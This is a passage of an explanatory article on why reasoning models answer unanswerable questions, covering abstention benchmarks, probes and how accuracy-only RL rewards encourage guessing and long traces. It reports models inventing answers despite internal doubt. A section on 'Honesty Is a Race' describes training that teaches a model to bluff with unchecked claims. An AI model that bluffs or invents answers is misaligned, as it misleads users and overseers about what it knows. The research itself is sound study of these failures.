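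One example is a question about the probability that three points are all less than a circle's radius apart, which omits how to choose the points and how to measure distance. A model without the special training assumed the usual contest set-up and calculated an answer. Its token probabilities showed little uncertainty along the way, so in this case there was no doubt to act on. Many mathematicians would make the same assumption, but most would state it.

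### Invented answers and traces that don't end

Models can fail in a second way on harder problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Each response could use up to 10,000 tokens.

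They sorted the responses into correct abstentions, answers that relied on invented information, and traces that reached the limit without an answer, which they call "cognitive fixation". The table shows results for three of the models on two sets of unanswerable problems, one mainly from mathematics competitions and the other from elementary word problems.

| Model | Problem set | Abstains | Invents an answer | Doesn't finish |
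|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | Competition | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| | Elementary | 30.7% | 53.3% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 14B | Competition | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| | Elementary | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Competition | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |
| | Elementary | 82.3% | 17.3% | 0.3% |

The most common failure was an unfinished trace on the competition problems and an unsupported answer on the elementary ones. An abstention rate alone would hide this difference, because it would group a model that is still working at 10,000 tokens with one that quickly makes up a number.

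The team then interrupted the failed traces and made the models answer immediately, at each "wait" in the unfinished traces and at paragraph breaks in the others. In more than half of the unfinished traces, the model could answer "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The same was true of a smaller but notable share of the traces with invented answers, and this share grew with model size.

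A model has many chances to say "I don't know" during a long trace, and some of these replies could be accidental. To check this, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high proportion gave the correct reason. But asking for an explanation tells the models that the question has no answer, so their explanations show that they could find the reason once told, not that they had already found it.

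The team also measured how much probability the models gave to "I don't know" when they produced it. This probability was lower in the failed traces than in those that ended in a correct abstention, and the failed traces produced "I don't know" at fewer of the interruptions. When the models answered anyway, they seem to have been less confident that they should abstain.

### Probes of internal activity

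Researchers can also look for signs of answerability in the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that they train on these numbers. Liu and colleagues used a linear one:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of internal values at one layer for one token, θ is the list of the probe's learned weights, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The team trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For a new problem, they averaged the probabilities over all the tokens written so far.

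The probes became more accurate as the traces went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on the competition problems and 0.87 to 0.97 on the elementary ones.

These scores include answerable questions, unlike the counts of doubting traces, so a probe that reacted to every problem would score badly. But the probes read the model's activity while it was writing. By the end of a trace, the text may already contain several statements that a number is missing. A probe could be detecting those statements, so it may add little to what a reader could see in the trace.

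*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) avoided this problem by probing five ordinary models at the last token of the prompt, before they wrote anything. The table gives AUROC ranges for two question sets, SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. CREPE consists of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption.

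| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its own answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The near-perfect result on SelfAware mostly reflects the wording of the questions. A classifier that saw only that wording reached 0.87. On CREPE, where wording helps much less, the probes were only moderately accurate, though still better than anything the models expressed when asked. Asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67. These tests used ordinary models and false premises, so the figures don't transfer directly to reasoning models and missing numbers, but they suggest that probe results from a single constructed test set are likely to be too optimistic.

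Liu and colleagues used a probe to stop a model's reasoning when the probe classified a question as unanswerable, and added an instruction telling the model not to assume anything. Abstention on the competition problems rose from 21% to 74% for one distilled model, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points across the five models. Tsvilodub and colleagues later tested this method with a small Qwen3 model on a wider mix of questions, including many from AbstentionBench. With the probe, the model abstained on a third of the answerable questions and 79.2% of the unanswerable ones, no better than the 79.4% of unanswerable questions it abstained on without the probe.

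### Whether the model knows and fails to act

Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can tell when a question is unsolvable but don't "dare" to abstain, and Liu and colleagues say that the models err knowingly. The argument has four premises:

1. The model expresses doubt on most unanswerable questions.
2. It does so because the question is defective, and not out of a habit of doubting every question.
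3. It has enough reason at that point to abstain.
4. It gives a definite answer anyway.

If all four hold, the fault lies in acting on the doubt, and teaching models to spot defects would not help much.

Ample evidence supports the fourth premise. The first holds for school problems with one number removed, but on the broader set that Gu and colleagues used, the two models detected only about half of the gaps. As far as the traces show, the models didn't notice the other half, so they can't have acted against their own judgement in those cases.

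The main objection to the second premise is that training may have taught reasoning models to question everything, in which case they would also express doubt about complete questions. Doubt is informative only if it is much more common on defective questions than on complete ones. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how often their judges found doubts about missing information in responses to complete questions.

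The usefulness of a model's doubt depends heavily on this false-alarm rate. Suppose that one in twenty of the questions people ask lacks a premise, and that a model doubts 95.5% of these. If it also doubts 10% of the complete questions, a doubt is correct about one time in three. If it doubts 90% of them, a doubt is correct about one time in nineteen, barely above the base rate of one in twenty. Even at the lower rate, a model that abstained at its first doubt would wrongly refuse about two complete questions for each defective one it caught.

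The word counts from Fan and colleagues give some indication of this rate. On complete GSM8K problems, the distilled DeepSeek model used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" only 0.4 times per response and "but" only 0.8 times, so the doubt it expressed on 83.3% of the incomplete problems is unlikely to be mere habit. QwQ used the same hedging words 12 times per complete problem and s1.1 used them 8 times, so their doubt rates of nearly 100% call for more caution. But hedging words can express doubt about anything, including the arithmetic.

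Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. In one version of their method, they used no probe and intervened whenever an interrupted model replied "I don't know". Abstention on the competition problems rose for all five models, for example from 17% to 53% for the distilled Llama model. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 0 to 6 points, depending on the model and the problem set. False alarms therefore did some harm, but less than a habit of doubting everything would have. The drop in accuracy may undercount false alarms, since a model could still solve a problem after the intervention.

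Prompting a non-reasoning model to look for false premises can make it object more often without making it much better at choosing when to object. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from CREPE and told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model explicitly challenged none of the false premises without this instruction and 74% of them with it, but it then also challenged 57% of the sound premises, in one case claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

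Using a probe to decide which questions received the instruction made Llama more selective. It challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, 75% of its challenges were aimed at a false one, up from 56%. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information that it had not used in its replies, but the probe still missed more than half of the false premises.

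Models drop most of their false doubts before they give a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. If reasoning models do raise many false doubts in their traces, the process that removes them could also be removing many correct ones.

The third premise, that the model has enough reason to abstain, is the hardest to test. When the probe indicated that a competition problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues made the models answer immediately. The distilled Llama model answered "I don't know" 30% of the time and Qwen3-8B 48%. With the added instruction, these rates rose to 78% and 75%. The problem and the trace were unchanged, which suggests that the models could abstain but didn't treat it as the expected response. But the instruction also mentioned signs of missing information, so it gave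 the models more reason to abstain as well as permission to do so.

Reasoning models often have useful evidence that a question is defective but give it too little weight in the final answer. This claim is weaker than saying that the models know the question is defective, and it fits these results better. How often this failure occurs depends heavily on how obvious the defect is.

### When more thought is justified

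A first doubt about whether a question can be answered is a good reason to check it again, because the missing number might follow from other information or from a well-known convention. A model that stopped at the first doubt would refuse many answerable questions.

A simple way to check whether a problem like Kyle's can be answered is to look for two situations that fit everything in the question but lead to different answers. If the discount was 20%, the book originally cost about $24.38, and if it was 25%, it cost $26. Both fit the question, so it doesn't determine the price. DeepSeek-R1 had mentioned both discounts by the ninth paragraph of its trace, and the other 30 paragraphs could not have made the price any more certain.

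Finding two such situations can be hard when the conditions interact. In the 360-student problem from the section on missing premises, the solver must choose enrolment numbers that satisfy every overlap between three subjects. A long trace that ends by showing two valid sets of numbers would not be overthinking. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their competition problems require substantial mathematical reasoning. On these, o1 averaged 4,189 tokens when a premise was missing and 2,502 when the problem was complete, and some of the extra text may have been necessary. It also abstained more often than any other reasoning model they tested, though still on fewer than a third of the problems.

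The test can show that a question's wording leaves the answer open, but not whether the user meant to leave it open. In the question about the prime minister, for example, two situations fit the wording, but a sensible reader would consider only one of them.

Stopping traces early is a poor substitute for such a check. When Liu and colleagues did this without the added instruction, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model left 21% of competition problems unfinished, down from 54%. Correct abstentions rose from 21% to 44%, but invented answers also rose, from 25% to 35%.

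## Why rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess

Reasoning models often write that a question lacks some information and then answer it anyway. One explanation is that, during reinforcement learning, developers reward correct answers and give nothing for "I don't know". This favours guessing on questions that have an answer, because a guess has some chance of being correct. Experiments so far suggest that the habit spreads to questions without an answer, although reinforcement learning is not its only source.

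### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a thousand.

A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the average score for answering is

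p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The complete version of the problem about Kyle's book gives a discount of 25% and has the answer $26. Suppose someone copies it into a test without the discount but leaves $26 in the answer key, and that a model's guess of 25% has a 30% chance of being right.

- With no penalty, answering $26 earns 0.3 points on average. Pointing out that the discount is missing earns nothing.
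- With a penalty of 0.25, answering earns 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.125. The guess still pays, because 30% is above the threshold of 20%.
- With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The threshold is now 50%, and the model does better to abstain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess for the same reason students do in an exam where a blank earns nothing. They prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0 and never gives 1 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The threshold for graders that penalise mistakes dates from 1970, when C. Chow published it for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

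Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 1 point for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A test can create the same incentive as the 3-point penalty by giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and deducting nothing for mistakes.

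The team examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

This affects which models look best. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives results for two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last column adds a score that subtracts 1 point for each mistake.

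| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The comparison also shows that a reasoning model can abstain often, at least on factual questions.

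*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, includes an experiment on what such scores encourage developers to do. The team gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the team stated the scoring rule in each question and scored the responses by it, the safeguard improved the results at every error penalty tested.

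Without the safeguard, the models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have done.

### From test scores to training

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss the tests that developers use to compare models and choose between training methods. In RLVR, the incentive to guess is more direct because training uses the same kind of score to update the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, had no term for a justified "I don't know" or for length, which the next section covers.

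Suppose GRPO uses this score on a group of 16 attempts at one problem, of which four are right, ten are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average, and each of the other attempts is 0.25 below it, so GRPO treats an abstention exactly like a wrong answer. But relative to the average, the 14 answers total 4 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 = +0.5, while the two abstentions total −0.5. The update therefore makes answering more likely overall and abstaining less likely.

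A problem has no such effect in two cases. If no attempt in the group abstains, there is no abstention to discourage. If every attempt earns 0, none is better or worse than average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

A truly unanswerable question would be a case of the second kind. Since no answer is correct, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, and neither becomes more likely. The proof by Kalai and colleagues has the same limit, because it assumes that some response would earn the point. So the reward doesn't directly favour guessing on unanswerable questions. To explain why reasoning models guess on them, we need four premises:

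1. The problems used in training all have answers.
2. Abstaining on them earns nothing.
3. Training therefore makes abstention rarer on those problems.
4. The change carries over to questions without answers.

The first two premises describe a training procedure, and they fit DeepSeek-R1-Zero well. They are less certain for DeepSeek-R1, because other models scored its responses to general questions for helpfulness and may have given some credit for abstaining. The derivation supports the third premise, provided that the model sometimes abstains on training problems at the start of training.

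The fourth premise does not follow from the derivation. A model could learn to answer every complete problem and still abstain whenever a number was missing. It would earn the same reward in training as a model that answers everything.

### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the fourth premise directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models with reinforcement learning on answerable mathematics problems and measured how often each refused unanswerable questions before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

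The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems that includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. The team kept 300 for evaluation and trained on the rest. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but doing so earned no more than a wrong answer. The team trained with PPO, an older method than GRPO, but the incentive was the same.

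The team made unanswerable problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems from DeepScaleR. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem didn't mention, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no alteration would look natural.

One of the original problems describes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which must be 7. The altered version doesn't say where the numbers start. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does leave the right average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69, so the problem no longer has a single answer.

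Competition problems are hard to check for this kind of defect, so two of the researchers checked them themselves. In a random sample of 300, they judged 87% of o3-mini's alterations correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. They agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The final test set contains only the 246 problems that people verified.

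They added 600 word problems from UMWP that people had labelled as unanswerable, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all the aliens are. The table shows how often each model refused after training.

| Model | UMWP | Altered competition problems | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
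| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The team reports that refusal rates fell for every model on every set. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%, a drop of 22 percentage points, or 73% in relative terms. According to the paper's summary, training can reduce refusal rates by more than 80%, which is also a relative figure and must describe steeper drops than this one. The absolute drops are smaller because the models started with low refusal rates, averaging between 0% and about 20% across the unanswerable sets. An 80% fall from 20% is a drop of 16 points.

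Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the UMWP problems before this reinforcement learning and 92% afterwards. The training removed most of the refusals the model still made, but most of its failures had an earlier cause.

The fall on SelfAware is the best support for the fourth premise, because the training contained only mathematics and SelfAware covers other subjects. But Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box. A model that explained which number was missing, without using that phrase, counted as failing. Training had used the same instruction and never rewarded that phrase. The study shows that the models used one phrase less often across several subjects, but it is weaker evidence on whether they also became less likely to ask for a missing number.

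The experiment offers some evidence that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. When the team replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on them, three of the four models refused far more often (a later section covers this fix).

### When training teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) offers a theory of when reinforcement learning pushes a model towards claims that nobody checks. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to label a short Python program "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm the answer, so training rewards the claim without checking it.

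Let b be the reward for saying "correct", r the reward for a working input, and p the chance that the model's input works. On a buggy program, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for the bug earns p × r on average. Training should favour honest attempts when

pr/b > 1

and bluffing when the ratio is below 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. They define collapse as giving the honest response on 20% of items or fewer. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at the task during training. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the decline in honest attempts. If the success rate rises quickly enough, honest attempts become worthwhile before the model has stopped making them.

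The researchers tested this explanation with a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward as at the start of training, so getting better at the task brought no extra reward. Below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

Abstention fits the same theory with the roles reversed. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Adding λ to all three rewards makes no difference to GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group average. The rewards become 1 + λ, λ and 0, so "I don't know" is now the response that always pays. Answering has the advantage when p(1 + λ) > λ, which is the earlier inequality again. Solved for the penalty, the threshold is

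λ* = p/(1 − p)

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with four different penalties. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and answered 70.1% of the rest correctly, so the threshold was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The table shows its results on 500 new problems after 100 training steps.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Abstains after training |
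|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the threshold) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times the threshold) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times the threshold) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times the threshold) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

With penalties below the threshold, the model kept answering almost everything. At a penalty of 2.93, it should have switched to abstaining, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 75%, so answering once again had a higher expected reward than abstaining. At 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, below the 90% it needed, and it stopped answering.

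A penalty therefore does not necessarily produce a model that abstains only when it is unsure. At a penalty of 9.38, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although the best policy was to answer the problems it could reliably solve and abstain on the rest. At penalties below the threshold, it answered most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to make answering the better choice. Only the run at 2.93 abstained somewhat selectively, on 11% of the problems that the model had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others.

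### How a habit spreads between questions

The GSM8K runs include no unanswerable questions, so they can't test the fourth premise directly. But they show that rewarding a model on some problems can change its behaviour on others, where a different response would have earned more reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov give an approximate formula for this effect in tasks where the model chooses between two verdicts. One training step changes the log-odds of a verdict on question j by about

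Δxⱼ ≈ η × Σᵢ Pᵢ × ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩

Here η is the size of the step, and Pᵢ is the push towards the verdict from the attempts at training question i. The term in angle brackets measures how similarly the two questions respond to changes in the model's parameters. When it is large, a push on one question also moves the verdict on the other, even if that question was never in the training data.

In the main logic-puzzle model, training updates from one kind of puzzle shifted the verdict on the other kind about as much as updates from that other kind did. It was as if training adjusted a single preference for one verdict across all puzzles.

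Bottman and Oblomkov used reinforcement learning to train a code model only on buggy programs, where answering "buggy" with a working input earned more reward. Before this training, the model recognised 80% of correct programs as correct. After 30 steps, it called every program buggy, including the correct ones, although it had never been rewarded for calling a correct program buggy.

A model trained only on answerable problems is in much the same position, because it is rewarded for answering and is never given a problem where it should abstain. The comparison is especially close for missing-premise questions. Each buggy program differed from a correct one in a single place, just as an incomplete problem may differ from the original by one sentence.

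The comparison is also limited because it comes from a single run of a model with 3 billion parameters, and the formula assumes that the model states its verdict at the start of its response. A reasoning model writes its trace first and may note several times in it that a number is missing, which gives the model more opportunity to treat the two kinds of question differently.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the habit of answering spreads only partly. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the model abstained on most of the mismatched stories but on few of the GSM8K problems with one condition removed. If training had made it answer everything, it would have failed on both. More likely, the habit spreads most easily to questions that look like the ones used in training.

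A collapsed model can also keep the information it needs for the right verdict, even though it no longer uses it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the internal activity of their logic-puzzle model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The collapsed models resemble a reasoning model that writes that the discount is missing and then gives a price, although these puzzles were artificial and the model had already learned to tell them apart.

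### Guessing with other causes

Models guess before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will invent an answer to at least a fifth of birthday questions. On this account, later training should correct the habit, but scoring by accuracy helps preserve it.

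The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a version after each of the later training stages, so abstention can be measured at each one. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good responses. The second is training on preferences between pairs of responses, and the third is RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each version on AbstentionBench, and the table gives the average abstention recall.

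| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

Abstention fell at the RLVR stage in both model sizes, as expected if rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, but only by one or two points, after preference training had raised it by ten. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers unduly influences how models handle uncertain questions. This result is consistent with that idea but supports it only weakly.

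The drop may be small partly because this stage changed the models so little. Average accuracy on the benchmark's answerable questions rose from 74% to 75% in the smaller model and stayed at 79% in the larger one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AIME about fivefold. Training that changes a model that much could also affect its other behavior more, but we can't tell from the Tülu results whether this happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

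Questions with an underspecified context, which include incomplete school problems, also differed from the average pattern. Abstention on them dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. That stage has no reward for correct answers and no penalty for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that its examples contained too few incomplete questions. A model that imitates answers to complete questions may learn to answer incomplete ones too.

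This is evidence that RLVR is not the only cause. So is the drop in abstention in the distilled Llama model, whose developers used no reinforcement learning. That model may have picked up a tendency to answer that DeepSeek-R1 learned from its rewards, or it may have learned to answer because most of its training examples contained answers.

Some of the gains the table shows in the earlier stages may come from practice on similar questions. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, and AbstentionBench uses other questions from the same collection. This overlap can't explain the sharp drop on underspecified contexts, because the parts of CoCoNot in AbstentionBench cover other kinds of question.

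## Why training does not shorten needless reasoning

The incentive to guess explains why a reasoning model ends with an unsupported answer, but not why it writes thousands of tokens first, since a ten-token guess would earn the same reward. The length comes partly from how GRPO and similar algorithms use rewards to update the model. When a model always gets a question right, its short and long answers earn the same reward, so training does not push it to be brief. When it gets a question wrong, a common way of averaging over tokens gives long answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

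### When every attempt is right

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, and the full formula also divides by the spread of the rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write it as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage, and training favours attempts whose advantage is positive. In the earlier example of 16 attempts with four right answers, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

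Now suppose the problem is 2 + 3 and all 16 attempts are right. Every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so training programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) An 80-token attempt and an 800-token attempt have the same advantage, so training does not favour the shorter one.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small distilled DeepSeek model with GRPO on eight school competition problems. Once the model solved all eight every time, the reward-based part of the training signal fell to zero and progress stalled.

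A zero advantage doesn't add needless checks either, so the thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 must come from somewhere else, such as text that the model learned to imitate or training on harder problems, where checking helps. Some of the habit was there before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, and it already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

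More training of the same kind doesn't seem to remove needless reasoning. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compared a distilled DeepSeek model with DeepScaleR, which had more post-training. All the models in the study wrote many unnecessary steps in over half of their responses, and DeepScaleR was not substantially better than the distilled model.

### How averaging spares long wrong answers

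When some attempts fail, length starts to matter. Standard GRPO adds up the effects of all the tokens in an attempt and divides by their number, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ divided by the attempt's length. If half the group is right, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the weights are:

| Attempt | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 80 | +1 | +0.0125 |
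| Right, long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, short | 80 | −1 | −0.0125 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −1 | −0.00125 |

Training divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in an answer ten times as long gets a tenth of the penalty. The model therefore learns to prefer long wrong answers to short ones. The reward for a right answer is divided the same way, which favours short right answers.

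This counterweight should help on easy questions, where most attempts are right, but it fades as the model improves. If 15 of 16 attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.26, which gives a weight of 0.0032 per token at 80 tokens and 0.00032 at 800. Training still favours the short answer, but weakly. When all 16 attempts are right, both weights are zero, so training applies no pressure towards brevity on the questions that are trivial for the model.

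Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with standard GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both, but under standard GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers. Because the team removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

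*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers a second test, using a fine-tuning method that resembles GRPO. Models that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned from right ones alone. The bias also appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, and all five divided by response length, although the published formula does not.

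Fatemi and colleagues agree about the direction of the effect but dispute the explanation. They point out that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so the division alone doesn't determine whether training favors longer or shorter responses. They argue instead from the special token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less probable at the point where the wrong answer stopped, so the model becomes more likely to continue, and a positive advantage does the reverse. This would happen even without averaging. But the final token is only one of hundreds whose probabilities the update changes, so their argument predicts the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it is large.

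In both accounts, training lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so neither directly explains long right answers to trivial questions. If these effects contribute to the thirteen solutions, it is because the model learns a general habit of reasoning at length on hard problems and carries it over to easy ones.

### Which problems lengthen traces

Fatemi and colleagues tested how the difficulty of the training problems affects length. They first used PPO on four olympiad problems that their small DeepSeek model never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer, and the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm tries to reduce, fell as they did. The team derives the average loss for a response of T tokens as roughly

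loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

R is the reward relative to the algorithm's prediction, and λ is a setting that is often 0.95. With R = −0.5, the loss is 10/T, or 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. The team treats the link between loss and length as direct evidence that reducing the loss makes responses longer. But part of that link is arithmetic, because the formula divides by T and so gives a longer response a smaller loss, whatever made it longer.

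On four problems that the model never solved, GRPO training instead soon led to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. Every reward was 0, so every advantage was 0, and only the penalty for drifting away from the starting model still affected training. That penalty was probably lower for short responses. These problems had answers but were too hard for the model. An unanswerable problem on which every attempt earns 0 would also produce advantages of 0, so the averaging bias would not lengthen the model's traces.

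On problems that the model sometimes solved, responses became shorter as accuracy rose, under both algorithms. The researchers then used PPO to train two distilled DeepSeek models on eight competition problems, without penalizing length. Average length over four test sets fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger one. On MATH500, accuracy fell by about three points. So reinforcement learning can remove a lot of surplus text, as long as the algorithm can still learn from the problems.

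These models started with long reasoning traces, unlike a base model that has not yet learned to reason at length. According to Hu and colleagues, outputs tend to shrink early in reinforcement learning, while the model acquires basic skills, and lengthen later as it learns to plan. The direction also depends on the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened responses to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward without a reasoning trace.

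### Recipes that change the averaging or charge for length

Dr. GRPO removes the averaging bias, but when all the answers to a trivial question earn the same reward, their advantages are still zero. A length penalty makes the rewards differ. If half the right answers take 80 tokens and half take 800, even a tiny penalty gives the short ones an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1 in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

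Two training methods aim length penalties at easy questions in particular. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) penalizes length more on simple tasks and little on complex ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) bases its penalty on difficulty and on how each correct answer's length compares with the average for correct answers to the same question.

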